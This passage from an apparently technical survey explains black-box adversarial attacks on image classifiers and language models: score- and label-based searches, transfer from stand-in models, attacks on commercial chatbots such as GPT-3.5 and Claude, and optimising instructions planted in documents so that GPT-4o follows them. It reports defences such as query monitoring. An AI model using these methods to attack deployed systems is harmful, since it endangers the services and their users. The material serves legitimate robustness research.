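The estimate is poor when the input is large and the directions are few. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. Here it is about √(*k*/*n*), which is about 0.014 for 50 directions on Inception v3. But repeated steps accumulate information. Half of the successful targeted searches by Ilyas and colleagues took at most 11,550 queries, enough for 5,775 directions. Together, those directions would have given a cosine of about 0.15 if the gradient had stayed the same throughout. For comparison, a list with 20% of its signs set correctly and the rest set at random has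 a cosine of about 0.2 if all the gradient's entries are equally large.

A better calculation from the same tests can hardly improve the gradient estimate. Each test gives one equation about the gradient, and a searcher with fewer equations than unknowns can pick the shortest gradient that fits them all. This least-squares estimate is the best available if the searcher knows nothing about the gradient in advance, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES gives nearly the same answer. To save queries, they therefore had to use prior knowledge about the gradient.

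### What a searcher knows before querying

They used two facts about gradients. One is that the gradient changes little from one step of a search to the next. The cosine between successive gradients in an NES search was typically about 0.9, so an estimate is still useful after the image changes. NES discards its estimate after each step and starts over.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so a searcher can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour. Tiles of 10 × 10 pixels reduce the number of unknowns for Inception v3 from 268,203 to 2,700. The tiled gradient is blurred, but it still points in roughly the same direction as the true one.

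Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry combined the two using bandit optimisation, a family of methods for problems where each choice reveals only its own payoff. The searcher keeps a guess at the gradient. In each round, they draw a random direction, add it to the guess and subtract it from the guess, then test each version with one query. They shift the guess towards the better version, move the image one step along it, and carry the guess over to the next round. With tiles, the guess has one value per tile and colour.

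The table shows results for 10,000 photographs on Inception v3. Any wrong label counted as success. The limit applied to each pixel value, and each search could use up to 10,000 queries.

| Method | Average queries when successful | Failures | Average queries on images that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandit, carrying the guess over | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandit, carrying the guess over and using tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

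On the images that NES could solve, the version that carries the guess over used 30% fewer queries than NES, and the full method used 59% fewer. The first column doesn't show the 30% saving because its average leaves out failed searches, and this version succeeded on many hard images that NES had failed on. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, failures fell from 34.4% to 15.5%.

### Square Attack

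Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, stopped estimating the gradient altogether. Their attack, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. For a limit of ε per pixel value, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount.
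3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the margin between the correct label's score and the highest other score, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the standard setting, the first squares cover 5% of the image. For Inception v3, their sides start at 67 pixels and shrink to 4 by the end of a 10,000-query search. The search changes every pixel by the full ε, except where the result is clipped at black or white, because successful changes usually have this form.

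Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network processes an image in small windows. A change affects a window most when it fills the whole window. A 6 × 6 square fills 16 windows of 3 × 3 pixels, a 4 × 9 rectangle of the same area fills 14, and a 2 × 18 strip fills none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square is the best shape whenever the number of changed pixels can form one.

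They also measured how much each choice contributed, using 1,000 photographs and the classifier ResNet-50. All the versions below succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Random for each pixel and colour | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | 339 |
| Square | Random for each pixel and colour | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 |
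| Square | One per colour | 73 |

On Inception v3, Square Attack needed 197 queries on average and failed on 0.3% of images. In the same test, the bandit method needed 957 and failed on 3.4%, slightly better than its original paper reported. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images, before any score had guided the search. At this limit, then, some of the attack's success comes from knowing what convolutional networks are sensitive to rather than from the scores.

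Its lead was smaller under a Euclidean limit, where the search cannot change every pixel by the full amount. Under that limit, it averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 7.1% of images, compared with 1,486 queries and 9.8% for the bandit method.

Large random changes also help against gradient masking. When a defence rounds its inputs, finite differences and NES can fail as a true gradient does, because their test steps are too small. Square Attack changes pixels by up to 2ε at a time, which is often enough to alter the rounded values. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues with a Euclidean limit of 2.5. The classifier had not been trained to resist changes limited in this way, and its gradients are misleading for them. Its accuracy was still 36.0% after PGD from 100 random starts, but 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

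The schedule for shrinking the squares was tuned by hand, and the best one varies with the target and the query budget. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead trained a small network to choose the size and colour of each square. The network sets the size from the number of queries so far and how often recent changes have helped. Training used gradients from a CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights they had, but the trained network needed only scores from the target. With it, the attack lowered the measured accuracy of other CIFAR-10 classifiers by up to 5.6% more than with hand-tuned schedules, and by up to 20% more on other image sets.

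### How the number of queries grows with the input

The theory of optimisation without gradients mostly deals with convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest value. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), Nesterov proved that searching along random directions usually takes at most *n* times as many steps as using gradients, where *n* is the number of inputs. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny kept this bound in the journal version.

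*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies scores that are noisy because each is computed on a random example, and proves limits that no method can beat. The table shows the number of steps needed to get within η of the lowest value, leaving out constant factors.

| Information at each step | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| A noisy gradient | 1/η² |
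| Two scores with the same noise | *n*/η² |
| One noisy score | at least *n*²/η² |

Two scores with the same noise are so much better because subtracting one from the other cancels the noise. This doesn't help if the target adds fresh noise to every answer. The *n*² in the last row is a worst case. For linear functions, one score per step does about as well as two.

For functions with corners, such as ReLU networks, Nesterov's bound for finite differences has a factor of *n*² instead of *n*. Duchi and colleagues reduced this factor to about *n* log *n* by shifting the input slightly at random before each pair of queries, so that the two queries are unlikely to fall on opposite sides of a corner.

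NES found an adversarial input for Inception v3 with 1,735 queries on average, although these bounds suggest that a score-based search on that model could need hundreds of thousands of times as many steps as PGD. The bounds don't apply directly because the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

One reason is that the searcher only needs a wrong label, not the lowest possible loss. Using *k* directions gives √(*k*/*n*) of the best step's effect, so a searcher who needs only a fraction *f* of that effect needs about *f*²*n* directions. If 5% is enough, the search takes about 670 directions, or 1,340 queries. The number still grows in proportion to *n*, but the factor *f*² is small. Tiles also reduce *n*.

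### Ranking replacements in text

A text searcher with score access can measure the actual effect of each replacement with one query. Log-probabilities are better for this than probabilities when the wanted answer is still unlikely. A replacement that raises the answer's probability from 0.01% to 0.02% adds only 0.01 percentage points, but it raises the log-probability by 0.69, as much as a rise from 10% to 20% would. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, so the searcher can credit a replacement that improves any part of the answer.

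Rounding hides small improvements. Suppose a replacement reduces the gap between the review classifier's two logits from 4.6 to 4.4. The log-probability of "negative" rises from −4.61 to −4.41, but a service that reports whole percentages returns 99% for "positive" both times. The gap would have to fall to about 4.18 before the reported score changed, so hill climbing could not use smaller improvements.

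A list of only the most likely tokens has a similar effect. As long as the target token is missing from the list, the searcher knows only that it is less likely than the last token listed, and can't tell which replacements make it more likely.

Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem for images by starting from a photograph that already had the wanted label. They then alternated between moving it towards the original image and raising the label's probability, while always keeping the label on the list. They used this method when they could see only the top label and its probability, the case that took about four times as many queries. The same method made Google's commercial image service return wrong labels that they had chosen. A text search could likewise start from an input that already puts the wanted token on the list.

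The searcher has to repeat queries when the scores are noisy. If identical queries return probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.035, a replacement that raises the probability by 0.1 stands out by two standard errors after two queries each with and without the replacement, and often after one. A replacement that raises it by only 0.01 takes about 100 queries each. Noise also inflates the highest score in any large comparison, by about 0.08 on average among 64 equally good replacements.

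In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) had to deal with noise of this size when they ran a search on Jev, a commercial model, in October 2026. Jev answers a fixed question about a text by returning a probability for each possible answer. They asked it whether an email mentioned a machine learning course, and similar questions about other documents, such as whether a news story was about sports. They then searched for a few words to add to the end of a text that would turn a correct "yes" into "no". The words could not mention the subject of the question, so "yes" remained the right answer.

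Their search kept the 16 best endings found so far, made 64 new ones from them by editing a few words, and queried Jev with each. Whenever a new best ending changed the answer, they repeated the query three times and accepted the result only if the answer changed in at least two of the repeats.

| | Emails | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, up to 2,000 queries each | 28 | 180 |
| Successful searches | 11 (39%) | 58 (32%) |
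| Median queries when successful | 1,287 | 1,380 |

A search of 2,000 queries on an email took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. All 28 email searches together cost $2.48, or about $0.23 per success. The success rate was still rising when the searches reached their limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes.

These counts leave out some of the work, because Liu and colleagues wrote several of the starting texts after seeing what earlier searches had found. The first two starting texts led to success in 5 of 16 email searches, and the later ones in 6 of 12. All the document searches began with the starting text that had worked best on emails.

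Using the scores made a large difference in a small comparison on three long emails, with 1,500 queries each. Random edits that ignored Jev's answers never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 0.07. The full search changed the answer on one email and reached 0.48 on each of the other two. Simple hill climbing from a single ending changed the answer on the same email but reached only about 0.25 on the others. Three emails are too few to show which of the two searches is better.

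### What commercial interfaces return

Jev returns probabilities because they are its product. Chatbot providers reveal less, and what they reveal varies between models. OpenAI's interface can list the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but not for every model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that the company's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had not provided log-probabilities since o1-preview.

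Some later models return log-probabilities if the developer switches reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user obtained them from both models this way, but got an empty list after requiring the answer to follow a fixed format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned all 20 with reasoning off, but the same request to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed. These are users' tests of models older than GPT-6, and support has changed between releases, so a searcher has to check each model with a test query.

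The explanations on the forum are guesses. One user thought that OpenAI wanted to hide information about its models' internal special tokens. Another, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, suspected that log-probabilities reveal things the company wants to keep private. The same user complained that the values were unreliable and quantised (rounded to fixed steps), which would cause both of the problems described above for a searcher.

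In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed. The reply was that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover what Google's own interface returns.

The fixed-format restriction matters most for classification, because developers who need one of a few labels have good reason to require a fixed format. When they did so on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the interface returned the label without a score.

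## Searching without scores

When a model returns only a label or text, a searcher usually can't tell from a query whether the last change helped. To get a usable signal, the searcher can work at inputs where a tiny change flips the label, use gradients or scores from a substitute model, or, if the target is a chatbot, ask it whether the change helped.

### Walking along the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's answer switches from one label to another. Labels are informative only near this boundary, so a searcher who sees only labels starts from an input the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong.

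Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such search that worked on large image classifiers. It starts from random noise if any wrong label will do, or from a photograph of the target class if the attacker wants a particular one. At each step it moves the image a short way in a random direction, without changing its distance from the original image. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It undoes any move that brings back the correct label.

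The share of sideways steps that keep the model's answer wrong shows whether the steps are the right length. If the boundary is nearly straight at that scale, about half of the steps should land on each side. If far fewer than half keep the answer wrong, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack shortens its steps.

On the ResNet-50 classifier, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, but it took about 1.2 million forward passes per image. Carlini–Wagner took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, about a twenty-fifth of the computation. The Boundary Attack used much of its computation to shrink changes that were already hard to see.

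Gradient masking doesn't affect this kind of search, which never uses a gradient. On networks with defensive distillation, the sign step failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its changes were about 8% larger than on an undefended network for handwritten digits and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into a direction

The Boundary Attack throws away every move that fails, although a failure also shows which way the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer. Each round of their search goes as follows:

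1. Blend the current image with the original, and use binary search to find the blend at which the label changes. Stay just on the wrong side.
2. Query the model at many points a tiny distance away, in random directions. Add up the directions that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the correct one.
3. Take a step in the resulting direction, which leads deeper into the region of wrong answers. If the label becomes correct again, halve the step until it doesn't.
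4. Return to step 1, which now ends closer to the original.

In symbols, step 2 computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where *u*_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one.

The two-input model from earlier, with its gradient of (1, −3), has a score of exactly 0 at (0.8, 0.6). The searcher wants "negative", so the best direction is (−1, 3). Four queries at a distance of 0.01 give these answers:

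| Direction | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | positive | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | negative | (0, 1) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | negative | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0.71, −0.71) | positive | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The contributions add up to about (−1, 2.4), 4 degrees off the best direction. If the searcher started at (0.9, 0.5) instead, where the score is 0.4, all four answers would be "positive" and the sum would depend only on which directions the searcher tried, so every round has to begin at the boundary.

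At the boundary, a label is nearly as useful as a score. If the boundary is straight, *B* labels give a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.8√(*B*/*n*), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for NES with *k* directions and full scores. With the paper's settings, the binary search takes only about 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image, while step 2 uses 100 in the first round and more in later ones. The overall search is long because it starts far from the original and has to follow a curved boundary back.

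Chen and colleagues compared their method with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the median Euclidean distance between the adversarial image and the original after a given number of queries to a ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
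| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

A distance of 2.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.006 per pixel value. HopSkipJump reached that distance in 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack had not quite reached it after 20,000. Producing a particular wrong label was much harder. The search then has to start from a photograph of something else, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it often gets stuck before it gets close to the original image.

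Ilyas and colleagues used a different substitute for scores. They added random noise to the image many times and measured how often the model still gave the wanted label. This fraction rises as the image moves away from the boundary, so NES can use it in place of a probability. NES needs thousands of these estimates, and each takes many queries, which is why their attack took a median of 2.7 million queries with labels alone.

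Both methods assume that the same input always gets the same label. One random label can make a binary search converge on the wrong point, so *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose labels vary.

### How far query counts have fallen

*RoBIC* (2021) describes how the number of queries label-only attacks need per image fell from around a million to tens of thousands, then thousands, and finally fewer than a thousand. *RayS* (2020) is one of the two methods in that last group. Like the score-based SignHunter, it considers only changes that move every pixel value equally far, up or down, and it does not estimate a direction. For each pattern of signs, it measures how far the image must move before the label changes, and looks for the pattern with the shortest distance.

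Like SignHunter, RayS flips signs in ever smaller groups. It rejects most flips with one query, which tests the new pattern at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct there, the flip is no improvement. The searcher runs a binary search to find the new distance only when the label is wrong.

The table compares it with HopSkipJump and with Square Attack, which uses scores. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05, and the query limit was 10,000. The Square Attack results come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used a different sample of 1,000 photographs.

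| | Sees | ResNet-50: average queries | ResNet-50: success | Inception v3: average queries | Inception v3: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 | 100% | 197 | 99.7% |
| RayS | Labels | 574 | 99.8% | 748 | 98.9% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 750 | 19.9% | 652 | 23.7% |

The averages leave out failures, so HopSkipJump's cover only the easiest fifth or quarter of the images. Comparing the best method of each kind, the search took about four to eight times as many queries when the scores were hidden. Ilyas and colleagues measured a factor of more than 200 in 2018, when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. The gap is smaller here partly because any wrong label counted, but also because algorithms had improved. RayS used fewer than half as many queries on Inception v3 as NES had needed with full scores.

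RayS also exposed classifiers that were less robust than they appeared. A CIFAR-10 classifier with standard adversarial training had 50.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 54.0% under RayS. Another, trained with a newer form of adversarial training, had 60.1% accuracy under PGD but only 42.5% under RayS. When an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, it is one of the warning signs of a misleading gradient listed earlier, so masking probably explains the 60.1%.

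Researchers were still improving these searches at the end of 2025. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) tests a ray search that is also guided by stand-in models.

Boundary searches are harder to use on text. There is no halfway point between two film reviews, so a searcher cannot run a binary search between them or make a tiny move in a random direction. They can start from a heavily altered review that gets the wrong label and put the original words back one at a time, but they learn little from each answer about which word to try next.

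### Why adversarial inputs transfer

A stand-in model is useful on its own only if adversarial inputs found on it transfer, meaning they also work on the target. They often transfer between networks that do the same task, even when the networks have quite different designs.

If adversarial inputs work by reversing fragile features in the data, as described earlier, an input that fools one classifier should also fool another trained on similar photographs, because the two learn many of the same fragile features. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 attacks on image classifiers in *BlackboxBench* and found that adversarial inputs transferred better between models trained with the same strategy. They attribute this to the models' relying on similar frequencies in the image, that is, on similarly fine or coarse detail.

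Other weaknesses are specific to one model, and a long gradient search will find those too. Repeating the sign step, for example, makes the attack stronger on the stand-in but weaker on other models. Many transfer methods therefore try to stop the search from fitting the stand-in too closely, for instance by resizing the image at random before each step or by attacking several models at once. The best pair of methods that Zheng and colleagues combined fooled the target models 78.5% of the time on average, counting any wrong label as a success.

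Adversarial inputs transfer much less reliably when the attacker wants a specific output. An input causes an error if it leaves the region where the target answers correctly, so a roughly right direction may be enough. Causing a particular error among a thousand labels requires reaching one region, whose borders may lie in different places in the stand-in and the target. Making a chatbot write an exact string is harder still. If each token of a 16-token string had an 80% chance of transferring to the target, independently of the rest, the whole string would transfer less than 3% of the time.

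### Combining a stand-in with queries

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using a stand-in model to shortlist GCG's token replacements. Only the final choice among them has to involve the target.

In the main experiment, each round began with the best text so far and generated 8,192 random variants, each with one token replaced. The stand-in model computed a loss for each variant, and only the 32 best went to the target, whose results determined what to keep. A stand-in that is wrong about many candidates can still be useful, because the search tests its choices on the target in every round, whereas pure transfer tests them only at the end.

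They tested this on 574 strings from the collection used in the GCG paper's test, again counting only exact reproductions. With the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna as the stand-in and the 7-billion version as the target, pure transfer succeeded on none of the strings and the combined search succeeded on 38.8%. The rate rose to 79.1% when the target served as its own stand-in, which means that many of the failures came from differences between the two closely related models.

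Mistral 7B was the stand-in for a commercial target, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It had no safety training, so it was useless for pure transfer, but it could still rank candidates. The search got GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 79.6% of the target strings at a cost of at most 10 cents each, though the starting text alone was enough for 28%.

This search did use scores, however. The target's loss was a sum of log-probabilities, which Hayase and colleagues had to reconstruct from what OpenAI's interface returned. OpenAI restricted those features in September 2023 and again in March 2024, after which the same search would have cost far more. The result for GPT-3.5 is therefore out of date, but the approach of combining a stand-in model with queries to the target has held up. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, both the best attack with labels and the best with scores used it.

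*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) takes the idea further by having the stand-in propose whole inputs instead of single replacements. If a share α of its proposals works on the target, the chance that at least one of *N* independent proposals works is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^N$$

With α = 1%, the chance that at least one proposal works is 63% after 100 proposals and 95% after 300. With α = 0, no proposal will work, however many are tried. Success depends on how far the stand-in's proposals overlap with the inputs that work on the target, and a searcher can't measure that overlap without querying the target.

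A model closely related to the target may be publicly available. Companies often fine-tune an open pretrained model, which means training it further on their own data, and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for adversarial inputs on several pretrained language models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Inputs transferred to a fine-tuned model significantly better from its own pretrained source than from unrelated models.

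Tan and colleagues propose that inputs transfer because fine-tuning leaves much of the model's internal representation intact. In support of this, a simple linear classifier could predict from the pretrained model's hidden activations which inputs would transfer. Hiding the fine-tuned weights therefore gives a company only partial protection if an attacker can tell which open model it started from.

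### Asking the model

A chatbot that returns only text can still answer questions about its input, including how confident it is in its interpretation. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers can guide a search for adversarial inputs.

They first compared stated confidence with true logits, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images. They ran Square Attack on a picture of a dog and asked the model at each step how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that the picture contained a dog. It almost always answered 0, 5 or 95. The logits changed gradually during the search, but the stated confidence mostly stayed the same, so it could not guide small steps.

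Comparisons worked much better. When the researchers showed the model two versions of the picture and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog, its answers agreed with the logits on average. It wrongly chose the new version only when the two were close. More often it wrongly rejected an improvement, which wastes a query but doesn't set the search back.

The main experiment used 57 ImageNet photographs that every target model recognised. Each search could use 1,000 queries and change each pixel value by up to 32/255, two and a half times the limit in the RayS tests. The search proposed random squares, as Square Attack does, and kept a new square if the model picked the changed image. An attack succeeded if the model's answer was then that the image did not contain the object. The transfer attacks used three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images with text, as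 stand-ins.

| Target | Comparisons only | Stand-ins only | Stand-ins, then comparisons | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
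| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

Square Attack uses only whether a score has improved, not the size of the change, so it would work just as well with a model that always compared two images correctly as with one that returned its scores. On the six models with log-probabilities, attacks using comparisons succeeded on 30% of images on average, and attacks using log-probabilities succeeded on 69%. The models' mistakes in comparing images probably account for much of the gap. The smallest Qwen model, for example, always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two. Llama-3.2-90B was an exception to the overall pattern, as log-probabilities succeeded less often than comparisons.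 This must be a weakness of the particular search, since more information can't make the best possible search worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they are better at making comparisons. The Qwen models fit that pattern. However, the results for the two Llama models differ by only one image, and Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, was the easiest of them to fool. With 57 photographs per model, the evidence for a general rule is weak.

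### Does hiding scores protect a model?

Withholding scores makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. With comparisons alone, the attack failed within 1,000 queries on half or more of the photographs for nearly every model in the table, even with a limit loose enough for the changes to be visible. Withholding scores hinders an attacker much less if they have a stand-in model. When the search started from transferred images, the average success rate on the same six models was 75% with comparisons and 92% with log-probabilities, while transfer alone reached 71%. Comparisons added most on models that the stand-ins matched poorly, such as Claude Opus 4, where the combined search succeeded twice as often as transfer alone.

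For text, hiding scores may protect even less. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a search could make a model follow an instruction planted in a document that it was supposed to summarise, translate or review. The search succeeded in 87.5% of cases on GPT-4o mini and 75.0% on GPT-4o when it used comparisons, and in 85.7% and 76.8% when it used log-probabilities. Before any search, the planted instruction had worked in 32.1% and 23.2% of cases.

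Asking the target model to compare inputs works only if it answers. Some models refused to compare certain inputs, and an attacker can't request a comparison from a service that only returns one label per image. Developers could also train models to refuse such comparisons, though people have many legitimate reasons to ask a chatbot which of two things is more likely.

Hiding scores may help more when combined with monitoring, because a searcher who learns less from each query has to send more queries, most of them nearly identical. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that looks for these near-duplicates and detects the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. The defence can't detect a search that runs entirely on a stand-in model, since the target then receives only the finished input.

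## What attention weights and hidden activations add

At every step, the searcher has to decide where to change the input and what to change it to. A searcher who sees only scores has to use queries to make both decisions. Attention weights can help with deciding where, because they show which parts of the input the model draws on most. They are less useful for choosing the change, because an attention weight is never negative and so can't show whether a word pushes the answer towards "positive" or "negative". Hidden activations contain far more information, but the searcher has to turn it into something usable, such as a replacement word or an estimate of the gradient.

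### Choosing which words to change

The usual way to rank words with scores alone is to delete each one in turn and see how much the score changes. For the five-word film review, that takes six queries, including one for the original text. For a review of 215 words, about the average in the IMDB collection, it takes 216 queries before the search tries any replacements. One forward pass through a model with attention gives a weight for every word.

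Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) used attention weights this way in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. They call the attack black-box, and they saw only the target's scores, not its attention weights or gradients. The attention weights came from separate networks that they had trained on other data. To attack a classifier of IMDB film reviews, they used a network trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, and vice versa. This is another use for a stand-in model, which here supplies a ranking instead of gradients or finished inputs.

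Their search combines each word's attention weight with a measure of how much a synonym could change the score. Testing every synonym of every word would take too many queries, so for each word, the search first groups the texts made by swapping in its synonyms. It does this with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar items the same short code. Each code has five binary digits, so there are at most 32 groups per word. The search queries the target with one text from each group and records the largest fall in the score for each word. It multiplies this fall by the word's attention weight, ranks the words by the result, and replaces them in that order until the label changes.

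On average, this took 75% fewer queries than four earlier searches. That average includes two population-based searches that use thousands or tens of thousands of queries per text, and the saving against those was at least 95% on BERT classifiers. The saving against TextFooler, which ranks words by deleting them, was smaller, at 34% on film reviews, 33% on restaurant reviews and 12% on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

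Maheshwary and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure how much attention contributed. The table shows average queries per adversarial input on BERT classifiers, with success rates in brackets. The first row is PWWS, an earlier search that used the same set of allowed replacements.

| How the search ranks words | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 1,584 (97.5%) | 1,014 (93.8%) | 190 (96.8%) |
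| At random | 508 (90.5%) | 306 (87.3%) | 60 (88.8%) |
| Attention only | 851 (94.0%) | 550 (91.0%) | 121 (92.4%) |
| Hashing only | 695 (95.3%) | 475 (90.2%) | 100 (94.3%) |
| Hashing and attention | 563 (96.4%) | 366 (92.6%) | 66 (95.1%) |

Adding attention to hashing cut queries by 19% on film reviews, 23% on restaurant reviews and 34% on MNLI, and slightly raised the success rate. This gain is useful but much smaller than 75%. Most of the saving over PWWS came from dropping its query-heavy ranking, since even a random order used about two thirds fewer queries.

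Attention alone used more queries than a random order, which is odd because neither ranking requires any queries. The averages leave out failed searches, and the random order failed more often, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Perhaps words with high attention weights tend to have more synonyms, each of which takes a query to test. Attention did choose better words in the sense that the search had to replace fewer of them. On film reviews, it replaced 9.3% of the words when it followed attention and 13.3% when it went in random order.

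### Concentrating on parts of an image

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights together with gradients to attack models that answer questions about images. These models have a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model that takes them as input. Many such models share the same publicly available encoder, so an attacker may have the encoder's weights without having the language model's. Mei and colleagues call this grey-box access, although it is white-box access to the encoder. They use the encoder's gradients to search for adversarial images, taking repeated sign steps much like those of PGD.

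The encoder divides the image into patches and adds a special token that gathers information from all of them. Mei and colleagues take the attention weight *a*ⱼ that this token gives to patch *j* in a middle layer, averaged over the layer's parallel sets of weights. They then turn it into a weight in the loss:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{a_i/T}}$$

The search pushes the encoder's output for each patch away from its original value and towards a "prototype", an average taken from a group of very different images. The gradient determines how to change the pixels, and the attention weights determine how much each patch matters. The search uses *T* = 1/20, so a patch with an attention weight of 0.10 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.05.

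Attention shifts as the image changes, so the full method recomputes the weights after 50 steps and then takes another 100. The table shows how much of its normal score LLaVA-1.5-7B lost on two captioning and two question-answering tasks when each pixel value could change by at most 4/255.

| Method | Steps | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search only | 100 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
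| With attention | 100 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| With prototype | 100 | 95.5% | 94.8% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| With prototype and attention | 100 | 95.3% | 94.7% | 76.6% | 54.2% |
| With prototype and attention | 150 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| With prototype and recomputed attention | 150 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 86.3% | 56.4% |

Fixed attention weights made little difference except on VQAv2, where they added about two percentage points. Recomputing them helped more, especially on TextVQA, which asks about text in the image. Even there, the attack without attention weights had already lowered the model's score from 37.1 to about 7.0, and recomputed weights lowered it only to about 5.1. Each task had 500 samples, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. Attention probably adds less here than in a search that has only scores, because a gradient already contains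 a rate of change for every pixel. Similarly, adding an attention term to the loss of a text search gave no consistent gain in a comparison covered in the next section.

In some research on images, "attention" means something other than a transformer's attention weights. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses a class activation map, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a classifier's answer. The map comes from a small stand-in network, SqueezeNet. The search can change only the highlighted pixels, and it uses the target's scores but no gradients.

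With 10,000 queries per image, the attack fooled ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 on all the test images. Wang and colleagues credit much of this to the map, but they compared the search with and without it on only one image, which is too few to show how much the map helps in general. The changes to that image were less visible with the map.

### Do attention weights show what matters?

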